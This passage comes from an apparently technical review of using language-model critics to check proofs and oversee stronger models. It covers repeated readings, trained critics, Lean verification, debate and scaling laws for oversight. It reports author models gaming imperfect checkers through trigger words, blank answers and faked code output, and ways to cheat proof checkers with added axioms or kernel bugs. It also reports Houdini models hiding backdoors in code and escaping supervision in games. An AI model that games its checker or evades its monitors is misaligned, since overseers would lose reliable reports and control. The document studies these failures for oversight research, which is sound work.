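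Even unrelated models are unlikely to miss flaws independently of each other, because some flaws are harder for every model to see. Suppose half of the flawed proofs have obvious flaws, which each of two critics misses 10% of the time, and half have subtle flaws, which each misses 50% of the time. Each critic then misses 30% overall, so if their misses were fully independent, both would miss 9% of the flawed proofs. If their misses are independent only within each half, both will miss 13%, and nearly all of the proofs they both miss will have subtle flaws.

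Independent critics also reject more correct proofs between them than critics with identical judgement. If each of two critics rejects 10% of correct proofs, together they reject 10% if their judgements are identical and 19% if they are independent.

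## What training, longer reasoning, repeated checks and formal proof add

Most critic scores come from a single reading, with one prompt, by a model that nobody trained specifically to find errors in proofs. Critics may therefore be able to find some of the errors they now miss. Getting a model to show an ability it already has is called elicitation, and it matters for critics. Longer reasoning raised their scores on Hard2Verify, and a set of twelve prompts let gpt-oss-120B find nearly all the errors in 140 flawed olympiad proofs.

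### Reading the same proof several times

Running one critic repeatedly is simpler than finding an independent second one. Majority votes over several readings barely help, but a stricter rule does. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any reading finds a flaw. They tried three versions:

- The critic reads the whole proof several times.
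- The critic reads the proof once for each short passage and looks closely at that passage.
- The critic reads the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error.

The third version worked best. It needs at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 readings over three rounds, and it reads closely only the proofs that passed the quick readings. On the 1,000 proofs of IMO-GradingBench, it raised the balanced F1 of GPT-5-mini from 76.8 to 83.3. The published figures imply that the model rejected about 66% of flawed proofs in a single reading and 82% with this method, while its acceptance of correct proofs fell from 92% to 85%. For the same number of tokens, the model gained more from extra readings than from longer reasoning.

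Some of the additional rejections were justified. Huang and colleagues examined a critic's rejections of proofs that the human graders had marked fully correct, and sorted its objections into three kinds.

| Critic | Serious error that the graders had missed | Minor slip | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

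For the three stronger critics, more than half of the supposed mistakes were correct rejections. Some of their measured error therefore comes from wrong labels, and IMO-GradingBench underrates strong critics that read carefully. Wrong labels explain little of the small Qwen model's error, because nearly all of its objections were baseless. However, the sample is small, and the reviewers had devised the method themselves and saw the critic's objection while reading each proof, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

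### Training a critic on expert annotations

Training can change what a critic notices in each reading. Kong and colleagues built the automatic checker that grades proofs in AdvancedMathBench by using reinforcement learning to train Intern-S2-Preview-35B, one of the lenient critics in their benchmark. During training, the model writes several critiques of the same proof, each critique gets a reward, and the model becomes more likely to write critiques like those that scored above the group's average.

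They compared versions of the critic with more and more of the following components:

1. **Reward for the verdict.** The critic earns a reward if it correctly calls the proof valid or invalid.
2. **Reward for the reasons.** gpt-oss-120b compares the critique with an expert's notes on the same proof, and the reward depends on how well the two agree.
3. **More annotation.** Experts annotated further proofs on which the untrained critic had given inconsistent verdicts.
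4. **Repaired proofs.** The models that had written flawed proofs revised them, following the experts' corrections. About 1,200 revised proofs passed a check by strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, and the critic trained on them as examples of valid proofs.
5. **Unanimous passes.** The finished critic reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable.

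The table shows the results on 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues had kept out of the training data. It scores verdicts only.

| Critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B, untrained | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Reward for the reasons as well | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| + more annotation | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
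| + repaired proofs | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| + eight unanimous passes | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding the critic for its verdicts mostly made it stricter. Its rejection rate for invalid proofs rose by 16 percentage points, but its acceptance rate for valid ones fell by 11. Rewarding its reasons helped it catch more errors without further reducing its acceptance of valid proofs. The additional annotated proofs then pushed it towards rejecting everything, because most of them were flawed.

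The repaired proofs brought by far the largest gain. They raised the critic's acceptance of valid proofs by almost 25 points and lowered its rejection of invalid ones by only 3, so it became much better at telling the two apart. A repaired proof probably differs from the flawed original only where the error was, so the critic would have to judge the mathematics instead of the style.

In a single reading, the trained critic, a 35-billion-parameter model, still rejected slightly fewer invalid proofs than GPT-5.5 did. Its advantage came entirely from accepting more valid proofs, which GPT-5.5 tends to judge too strictly. The critic seems to have learned largely the experts' standard for how much a proof must spell out, which would mean that training drew out ability the model already had.

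The final rates correspond to accepting 27 of 34 valid proofs and rejecting 51 of 60 invalid ones. With so few proofs, chance alone would typically shift the acceptance rate by about 7 points and the rejection rate by about 5. Kong and colleagues describe the result as generalisation to unseen proofs, which leaves open whether the critic had trained on other proofs of the same problems.

### What eight unanimous passes show

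The last step shows how little the eight readings differ. If they were independent, a valid proof would pass all eight with probability 0.814⁸ ≈ 0.19, but 79.4% of valid proofs did. An invalid proof would pass all eight with probability 0.23⁸, which is less than one in 100,000, but 15% of invalid proofs did.

These numbers fit a simple model in which the critic always accepts some proofs, always rejects others and decides the rest by a coin flip each time it checks them.

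| | Always accepted | Coin flip | Always rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs | 79% | 4% | 17% |
| Invalid proofs | 15% | 16% | 69% |

Real proofs will not fall so neatly into three groups, but in this simplified model, extra readings catch the flawed proofs on which the critic's verdict varies. They do not catch the 15% that it accepts every time, and further readings would hardly lower that figure. Repetition also adds few false alarms, because the critic's verdict varies on so few valid proofs. If its false alarms were random, requiring every reading to accept a proof would lead it to reject many more valid ones.

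Catching the errors in the 15% requires changing how the critic reads, such as by using a different prompt, a different model or more training. But all the training so far has relied on experts who could identify what was wrong with each proof.

### Training a critic, a checker of critiques and a prover together

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to do without the experts after an initial phase. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, began with 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests. A model wrote proofs, and experts gave a sample of them a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The critic learned to list a proof's faults and predict the score. If the expert's score was s and the critic's was s′, the reward was:

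reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Under this reward, a critic that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full reward even if it invents the flaw. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the critiques too, and trained a second model to check whether the faults in a critique exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the critic's original reward by this checker's grade. The checker's average grade for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. Because the checker's grades were also part of the reward, some of the rise may only show that the critic had learned to satisfy the checker.

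The third part of the system is the prover, the author model. Before this training, a prover that had to assess its own proof tended to declare it correct even when the critic could easily find faults. Shao and colleagues made it write a proof followed by a self-critique, and rewarded both:

reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-critique)

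A prover can earn a reward of 1 if it submits a correct proof and rates it as correct. If the proof is fundamentally flawed, the prover earns up to 0.24 for describing the flaws accurately and nothing for rating the proof as correct. It therefore earns the most by fixing the flaws it finds and reporting any it cannot fix.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder to find, and experts took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues then automated the labels:

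1. The critic writes many separate critiques of the same proof.
2. The checker examines each critique that reports a fault, several times, and keeps it if most of the checks confirm the fault.
3. If enough of the harshest critiques survive, the proof gets their low score.
4. If no reported fault survives, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to an expert or are dropped.

This procedure replaced all human labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. It relies on many readings finding more errors than a single critique, and on a reported fault being easier to confirm than to find.

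The procedure can train a critic to reliably catch errors that it rarely catches now, but it can't teach the critic to catch an error that it never notices. If a critic notices an error in 5% of its readings, 64 readings will all miss it only about 4% of the time. If it notices the error once in a thousand readings, that figure rises to 94%. When every reading misses the error, the procedure labels the proof "correct", and training rewards the critic for accepting it.

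Even so, the finished system did well on hard contests. For each problem, a single model wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each proof, then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 critiques or it reached the limit of 16 rounds. Expert graders judged its final proofs complete for five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO, four of the six of the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and eleven of the twelve of the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. All 20 of these had passed every critique. On the other four problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own attempts.

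This is some of the best evidence that a model can criticise its own work reliably after suitable training. The search favoured proofs the critic rated highly, which should have brought out any errors it tends to miss, yet the experts agreed with it. But there were only 24 problems, and the experts saw one selected proof for each, so the result doesn't show how often flawed proofs pass. The method also takes a lot of computation, since the first round alone requires 4,096 critiques per problem.

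The grading rules also helped. A proof could cite a published result only if it also proved that result, so the critic could object to any gap. Research proofs depend on published theorems, so a critic that followed this rule would reject almost all of them.

### Learning from known answers

Reference solutions are another source of labels. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), who also built RealCritic, used them to train a critic called SCRIT in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. Qwen2.5-72B wrote its own training critiques with a correct solution to the same problem in view. It first noted the key ideas in the correct solution, then criticised the solution under review step by step and wrote a correction. It then checked this correction and discarded the critique if the correction seemed wrong. Finally, it trained on the remaining critiques without the reference solutions,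 so that it would learn to find errors unaided.

The trained critic improved on every subset of ProcessBench. In a version of the test that also required a correct repair, its average balanced F1 on ProcessBench and a similar benchmark rose from 37.8 to 45.0, compared with 58.9 for o1-mini. Nearly all the benefit came from the reference solutions. When Qwen2.5-72B trained on the same number of its own critiques written without reference solutions, its score rose by less than a point, because it often approved wrong solutions and learned to keep doing so. Inserting errors into correct solutions did not work well either, because the model mostly inserted simple arithmetic mistakes or confused one variable with another.

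SCRIT yields less training data as problems get harder. The model's critiques passed its own check for 91.8% of solutions to GSM8K problems but only 27.1% of solutions to olympiad problems. The method also needs a correct solution from the start, which nobody has for an open problem.

An earlier method also depended on a stronger model, so it works only while one exists. Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, collected 76,321 critiques from GPT-4o, which was often given a reference solution or a note about where the error was.

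Developers already train models to solve problems with known answers, so it would be convenient if this also made the models better critics. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One version was rewarded only for solving problems, and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right.

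Training models to solve problems hardly improved their ability to judge their own solutions, but training them to judge made them about as good at solving as training them to solve did. The versions trained to judge averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the versions trained to solve. The largest model also needed about a quarter as many tokens after learning to judge. Chen and colleagues suggest it had learned to recognise when a check was worthwhile.

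The results are less clear when the models judge solutions by another model. The table shows how often their verdicts were right.

| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

For the 7B model, training to solve problems helped almost as much as training to judge solutions, so the two skills may be more closely linked in larger models. But results from three models with at most 7 billion parameters can't show whether this holds for frontier models. The results are also plain accuracies, so part of any gain may only reflect a change in how strictly the model judges.

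The labels in this experiment again came from known answers. Chen and colleagues also dropped every problem that a model got wrong on all its attempts, because it could learn little from such problems. The models therefore never practised on problems beyond their ability, which are the ones that matter when a critic judges a stronger author.

### Formal proof as a replacement for critique

A proof in Lean can be checked without a critic or a label. The author writes the theorem as an exact statement and the proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier theorems. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that the kernel is small. Other programs can also check an exported proof independently. The kernel rejects a proof that omits a lemma or uses a theorem without establishing its conditions, both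 of which are gaps that model critics miss in ordinary prose.

A proof assistant's kernel applies the same rules to every proof, however fluently it is written, so unlike a model critic, it doesn't miss more errors when the author is stronger.

An author could still cheat in ways that have nothing to do with the mathematics. It could declare the theorem itself to be an axiom and then cite it. *FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a test of formal proof-writing, therefore rejects any proof that adds an axiom. An author could also exploit a bug in the kernel. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, acknowledges that Lean has had a bug that could let false proofs through, and lists four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof.

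Nine days later, the Lean community had to answer those questions for the most famous problem in number theory. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The hypothesis concerns the points at which a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. Apart from the negative even integers, they should all have real part ½. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on these grounds:

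1. **The statement is right.** It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had examined it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it the year before, so Alpöge could not have shaped it to suit the proof.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counted 175,187 modules and no errors.
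3. **The code proves that statement.** Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with the one in Mathlib and found them identical.
4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's own kernel and several checkers written by other people accepted it. Sutherland found that it depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

One of those checkers verified the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. A critic that makes occasional mistakes could not reliably check a proof this long, however well trained. If it wrongly objected to one line in a million, and its errors were independent, its chance of accepting a correct proof of this length would be about 4 in 100 million.

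The certification did not require anyone to understand the argument. Two days after the release, nobody yet had, according to *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a report by KIberblick, a German site about AI. Unlike a critique, the kernel's acceptance gives a reader no reasons to check.

### What people or critics still have to judge

Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, and a careless subtraction can change the theorem. For this reason, Ravi and colleagues had at least one other person review every statement in their test. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because its statement was short, famous and already in the library, but new results, such as those OpenAI published in August 2026, often need many new definitions.

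Lean code that compiles may prove only part of what a paper claims, as some of OpenAI's October manuscripts show. Xena reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, and that the three withdrawn ones did not. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mastodon, the Xena post counts about 38 of 290 theorems for which the code does not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the code compiled could easily have assumed that it proved the conjecture. As of mid-November, nobody had applied Xena's tests to the whole release.

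Checking that a formal statement matches the informal statement it is meant to express is still a form of critique, and a model can get it wrong. It is a much smaller task than checking a proof, since the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter. ProcessBench, Hard2Verify and AdvancedMathBench do not measure how well models do it. A Lean proof establishes the theorem but does not verify the argument in the accompanying paper, which may take a different route and contain errors.

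The other limit is how much mathematics authors can formalise, and that amount is growing quickly. In March 2026, the best model that Ravi and colleagues tested proved 33.5% of 200 graduate-level statements in Lean. By November, Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) offered instructions for any mathematician with a frontier model subscription to formally verify their own papers. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly could cause lasting damage.

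## What the evidence means for overseeing stronger systems

The case for using critics to supervise stronger models has three premises:

1. People cannot check all of a stronger model's work themselves.
2. A weaker model that people trust can check it for them.
3. The weaker model's verdicts can gate the stronger model's work, so that people use only what the critic accepts, or train the stronger model, by rewarding it for what the critic accepts.

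Each premise depends on a different measurement. How far people fall short depends on how long experts take and how often they are wrong. In mathematics, time has so far limited experts more than error has. Hard2Verify's annotators spent about two and a half hours on each solution, while pairs of judges for the Open Proof Corpus agreed on nine out of ten proofs.

Measuring a critic also depends on those experts, because calculating its TPR or TNR requires graded proofs. If models start to write proofs that no expert can follow, nobody will be able to measure a critic on them directly. A supervisor would have to extrapolate from easier proofs by weaker authors, even though both rates change with the problem's difficulty and the author's strength.

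Whether a weaker model can check a stronger model's solutions depends on its true positive and true negative rates for solutions by that model at that level of difficulty. But high rates do not show that people can trust the weaker model, since it could judge benchmark proofs accurately and still pass flawed work elsewhere. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) points out that oversight is especially important when people do not know whether they can trust any AI model. None of the mathematics benchmarks tests whether the model doing the checking can be trusted.

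Using a critic to decide which proofs to accept also requires knowing the probability that an accepted proof is valid. Using it to train the model that writes the proofs requires knowing how the critic errs on that model's work once the model has learned what earns a reward.

### What an acceptance is worth

The value of an acceptance depends on how many of the author's proofs are valid to begin with. If that share is p, then:

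probability that an accepted proof is valid = (TPR × p) / (TPR × p + (1 − TNR) × (1 − p))

As a critic in AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of flawed ones. If it judged 1,000 proofs at these rates and 100 were valid, it would accept about 79 valid proofs and 240 flawed ones, so only about a quarter of the accepted proofs would be valid.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of valid proofs. The 10% share is hypothetical, and the rest are scores that Kong and colleagues report for models writing proofs.

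| Author and problems | Valid before the critique | Valid among accepted proofs | Flawed among rejected proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, undergraduate | 64.5% | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5, doctoral | 48.9% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, doctoral | 17.8% | 39% | 94% |
| Hypothetical | 10% | 25% | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120b, doctoral | 2.2% | 6% | 99% |

The critic's two rates are the same in every row. But as the problems get harder for the author, there are more flawed proofs for the critic to catch or miss, so its rejections become more trustworthy and its acceptances less so.

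Equivalently, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by TPR / (1 − TNR), which is about 3.0 for GPT-5.5 and 1.6 for Claude Opus 4.8. The critic that Kong and colleagues trained on expert annotations reaches 5.3 on its own small test set. To raise a proof's probability of being valid from 10% to 95%, an acceptance would have to multiply the odds by 171. A critic with GPT-5.5's TPR would need a TNR of about 99.5% to do that.

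These figures are rough because the proofs behind the critic's two rates were unusually hard to judge, and because the table assumes that the critic catches every author's errors equally often. In the first two rows, GPT-5.5 is also judging its own proofs.

When a stronger model writes the solutions, more of them are correct to begin with, but a critic's acceptance adds less evidence. In the fifteen-model grid, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and by only 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. A user who trusts an accepted solution by Qwen3-32B is therefore relying almost entirely on how often that model is correct, which somebody has to measure without the critic.

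A gate also becomes weaker if the author can resubmit. Suppose an author cannot solve a problem and submits eight different flawed proofs to a critic with GPT-5.5's rejection rate. If the verdicts are independent, at least one proof passes 92% of the time. A supervisor who sees only the accepted proof would not know about the other attempts, so a gate should record how many times the author tried.

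### Why training favours the errors a critic misses

Training applies the same kind of selection thousands of times and changes the author after each round. In a common method, the author writes a group of solutions to one problem, and the critic gives each a reward r of 1 or 0. The training procedure then compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

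Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose all eight proofs in a group are flawed and the critic accepts two of them. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two accepted proofs have an advantage of +1.7 and the other six have −0.6. The author learns to write more proofs like the two whose flaws the critic missed. On problems that the author cannot yet solve, it earns a reward only when the critic makes a mistake.

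A critic's mistakes do little harm if they are random. Gupta and Joshi explain that random errors multiply the learning signal by J = TPR + TNR − 1, and that the model writing the solutions still learns in the right direction as long as J is positive. At GPT-5.5's rates J is 0.52, so random errors would roughly halve the signal. For Qwen2.5-72B judging Qwen3-32B, J is at most 0.17.

But a critic's mistakes usually depend on what the solution contains, and the model writing the solution can learn to include whatever triggers them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained the models against a checker that had the right answers but also one deliberate fault.

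| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Slower progress, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower progress, with a similar final result |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

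By about step 50, the checker that accepted near misses was passing almost every wrong answer. Nearly all answers earned the reward, so the models had little left to learn from.

The two trigger words had different effects because of the habits that came with them. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, but one that learned to include "python" wrote code and then made up its output, since nothing ran the code. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of the correct answer, 79.637.

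The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, and accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In one comparison, accuracy collapsed when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, but only leveled off when it accepted them on both sides, even though its error rate was then higher. A supervisor therefore can't tell from a critic's true negative rate (TNR) on a fixed benchmark whether the critic is safe to train against.

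Language models used as judges have shown similar failures. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers with a stock opening. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training collapsed in five of ten runs on competition mathematics, mostly because the model being trained had learned to submit nothing.

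A supervisor would notice blank answers but could find subtler faults harder to see. Nearly 90% of the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted in AdvancedMathBench had unjustified reasoning or an incomplete structure. Training an author model against such a critic might remove obvious errors from its proofs while teaching it to skip over the hardest step. The First Proof referees already saw this pattern in research-level proofs, though its cause is unknown. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured, during training, how often author models learn to exploit a critic's errors.

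The known remedies mostly require correct labels. In the arithmetic experiments, training that had levelled off recovered when a perfect checker was used every tenth step. Preventing a collapse required one every second step, and even then the model kept using the trigger word. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a method that leaves the author unchanged. Each round trains models to translate the author's solutions for the critic, then retrains the critic, but this training also uses problems with known answers.

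Shao and colleagues' DeepSeek system is still the best evidence that training against a critic can work for proofs, but it also began with expert scores.

### Weak critics as advisers

A critic might help a stronger model even if it can't judge that model's work. In Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, the weak model only has to suggest how the stronger one might revise its answer, for example by checking a boundary case. The stronger model then decides what to change.

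Jin and colleagues tested this on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Qwen3-8B solved 43 problems (71.7%) on its first attempt and 45 (75.0%) after revising its answers in response to critiques by Qwen3-1.7B, which solved only 40.0% by itself. Chance alone would typically move a score on 60 problems by about 6 percentage points, so this gain is weak evidence that the critiques helped.

When each model had two or four attempts per problem and needed only one right answer, the critiques made no difference. With 16 attempts, the critiques again added two solved problems. The comparison also lacked a version of Qwen3-8B that revised its answers without a critique, so any gain could come partly from the second look itself. This is not especially likely, because Lu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gain almost nothing from reviewing their own work.

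Results outside mathematics show how much the quality of a critique matters. Jin and colleagues gave Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, 16 attempts at each of a set of graduate-level science questions. They varied the critique and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right.

| Critique | Questions solved |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| A new critique for each attempt | 90.4% |
| The most helpful one, reused | 92.4% |
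| A random one, reused | 87.4% |
| The least helpful one, reused | 83.3% |

The researchers identified the most and least helpful critiques by checking whether each had turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, which a supervisor without an answer key could not do.

The training method has the same limitation, since much of its supervision comes from known answers. It trains the stronger model to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given after reading one. But it keeps a critique only if the critique is relevant and the revised answer is correct, which removes critiques that misled the model. With a smaller pair of models, accuracy on 121 held-out science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last of ten rounds.

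Advice also differs from oversight. It can help a model that is trying to get the right answer, but the model can ignore it, and advice alone doesn't stop a flawed solution from reaching the user.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Another approach divides the work between a strong critic, which finds faults, and a weaker judge, which decides whether they are real. In a debate, two strong models argue before the judge. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for an answer unopposed.

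*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early, large comparison of oversight methods on nine sets of questions, including grade-school mathematics. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy on every type of task. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

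Kenton and colleagues also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. The judges were then equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so training the consultant on their verdicts could have reinforced its mistakes. Judges in debates were better at rejecting a wrong choice. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers did not train any of them in the experiment.

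More recent models have done better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model wrote a solution and a second copy of the model acted as critic, free to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The last column shows how much debate changed the judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions, compared with consultancy.

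| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

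Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings, although a simpler prompt reduced the gain in the first row to 7.3 points. In those three, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful kind of improvement for training, because a model learns to repeat accepted mistakes.

Two conditions held in the successful pairings and failed in the others. The critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the judge gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one. Elasky and colleagues treat these conditions as a hypothesis because they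 have only five pairings.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts in the successful pairings unchanged. A supervisor could therefore get most of the gain from a single critique without running a full debate.

In the successful pairings, the weaker judge's accuracy ended up within 3 points of the strong critic's, so the method relies on the critic being both capable and honest. But the critic was the same model as the author. People who don't trust the author have no obvious reason to trust a copy of it, and the two may share blind spots. The critics here also had no reason to deceive the judge. Finally, the results come from code and puzzles, where a critic can often point to a failing input or an inconsistent grid. It is harder to give such evidence for a gap in a proof.

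*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker by a known amount. They had models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to supervise and the other, the Houdini, tries to escape supervision. Each model received two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is:

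p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The Guard wins half the time if the ratings are equal, and one game in eleven if the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

The researchers then related these ratings to a measure of general ability, the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They assumed that a model's rating in a game is flat while the model is too weak to play, rises in a straight line as it improves, and levels off once it has mastered the game. Comparing the slopes of the rising sections shows whether extra ability helps the Guard or the Houdini more.

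In the debate game, two debaters argued for opposite answers and the Guard judged. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In another game, the Houdini hid a backdoor in a program and the Guard had to spot it. Extra ability helped the Houdini more there because stronger models produced more backdoors that worked, though those backdoors were no harder to detect.

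Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to study a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so three steps that each succeed 90% of the time give 0.9³ ≈ 73%. More steps make each gap smaller but add another chance to fail. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a general gap of 400 points were:

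| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape from a company | 9.4% |

At this gap, the model predicts that the judge in a debate does barely better than chance. The figure for debate is much higher than the others mainly because a judge that picks a side at random wins 50% of the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

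These estimates assume that the steps of the chain are independent and that every model falls exactly on its fitted line, with no levelling off. The Houdinis were following instructions to deceive, and Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect which style of answer people like. The method is probably more useful than the particular numbers.

Nobody has published such a curve for mathematical proofs, but the fifteen-model grid contains similar data. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of one author's wrong solutions and 17% of another's. Under the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 400 points between the two authors in getting wrong solutions past that critic. This compares only one pair of authors and leaves out the critic's verdicts on correct solutions. A full curve would need many authors and critics, with experts grading the proofs.

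### From mathematics to other work

Most of what researchers know about critics comes from mathematics and similar subjects. Of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, most used mathematical tasks, and none trained agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. Supervisors will also want critics for research plans, business decisions and medical advice, where critics could be more or less reliable than they are in mathematics.

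On one reading, mathematics is the easy case for a critic, because a proof either establishes its statement or does not. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) takes roughly this position, noting that models trained to supervise individual steps work best where each step has a checkable answer, and that open-ended work often lacks such answers. On this view, a critic that misses a quarter of invalid proofs will do worse at critiquing a strategy document.

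Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge scored answers to medical questions against a list of written criteria. As training went on, a weak judge became more generous, and the share of its newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge did not show this trend, yet judges that had not seen the criteria still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The strong judge had applied the criteria properly, but the criteria were a poor description of a good answer. A theorem's statement can also misrepresent what people want, but once the statement is fixed, there is no comparable doubt about what counts as success.

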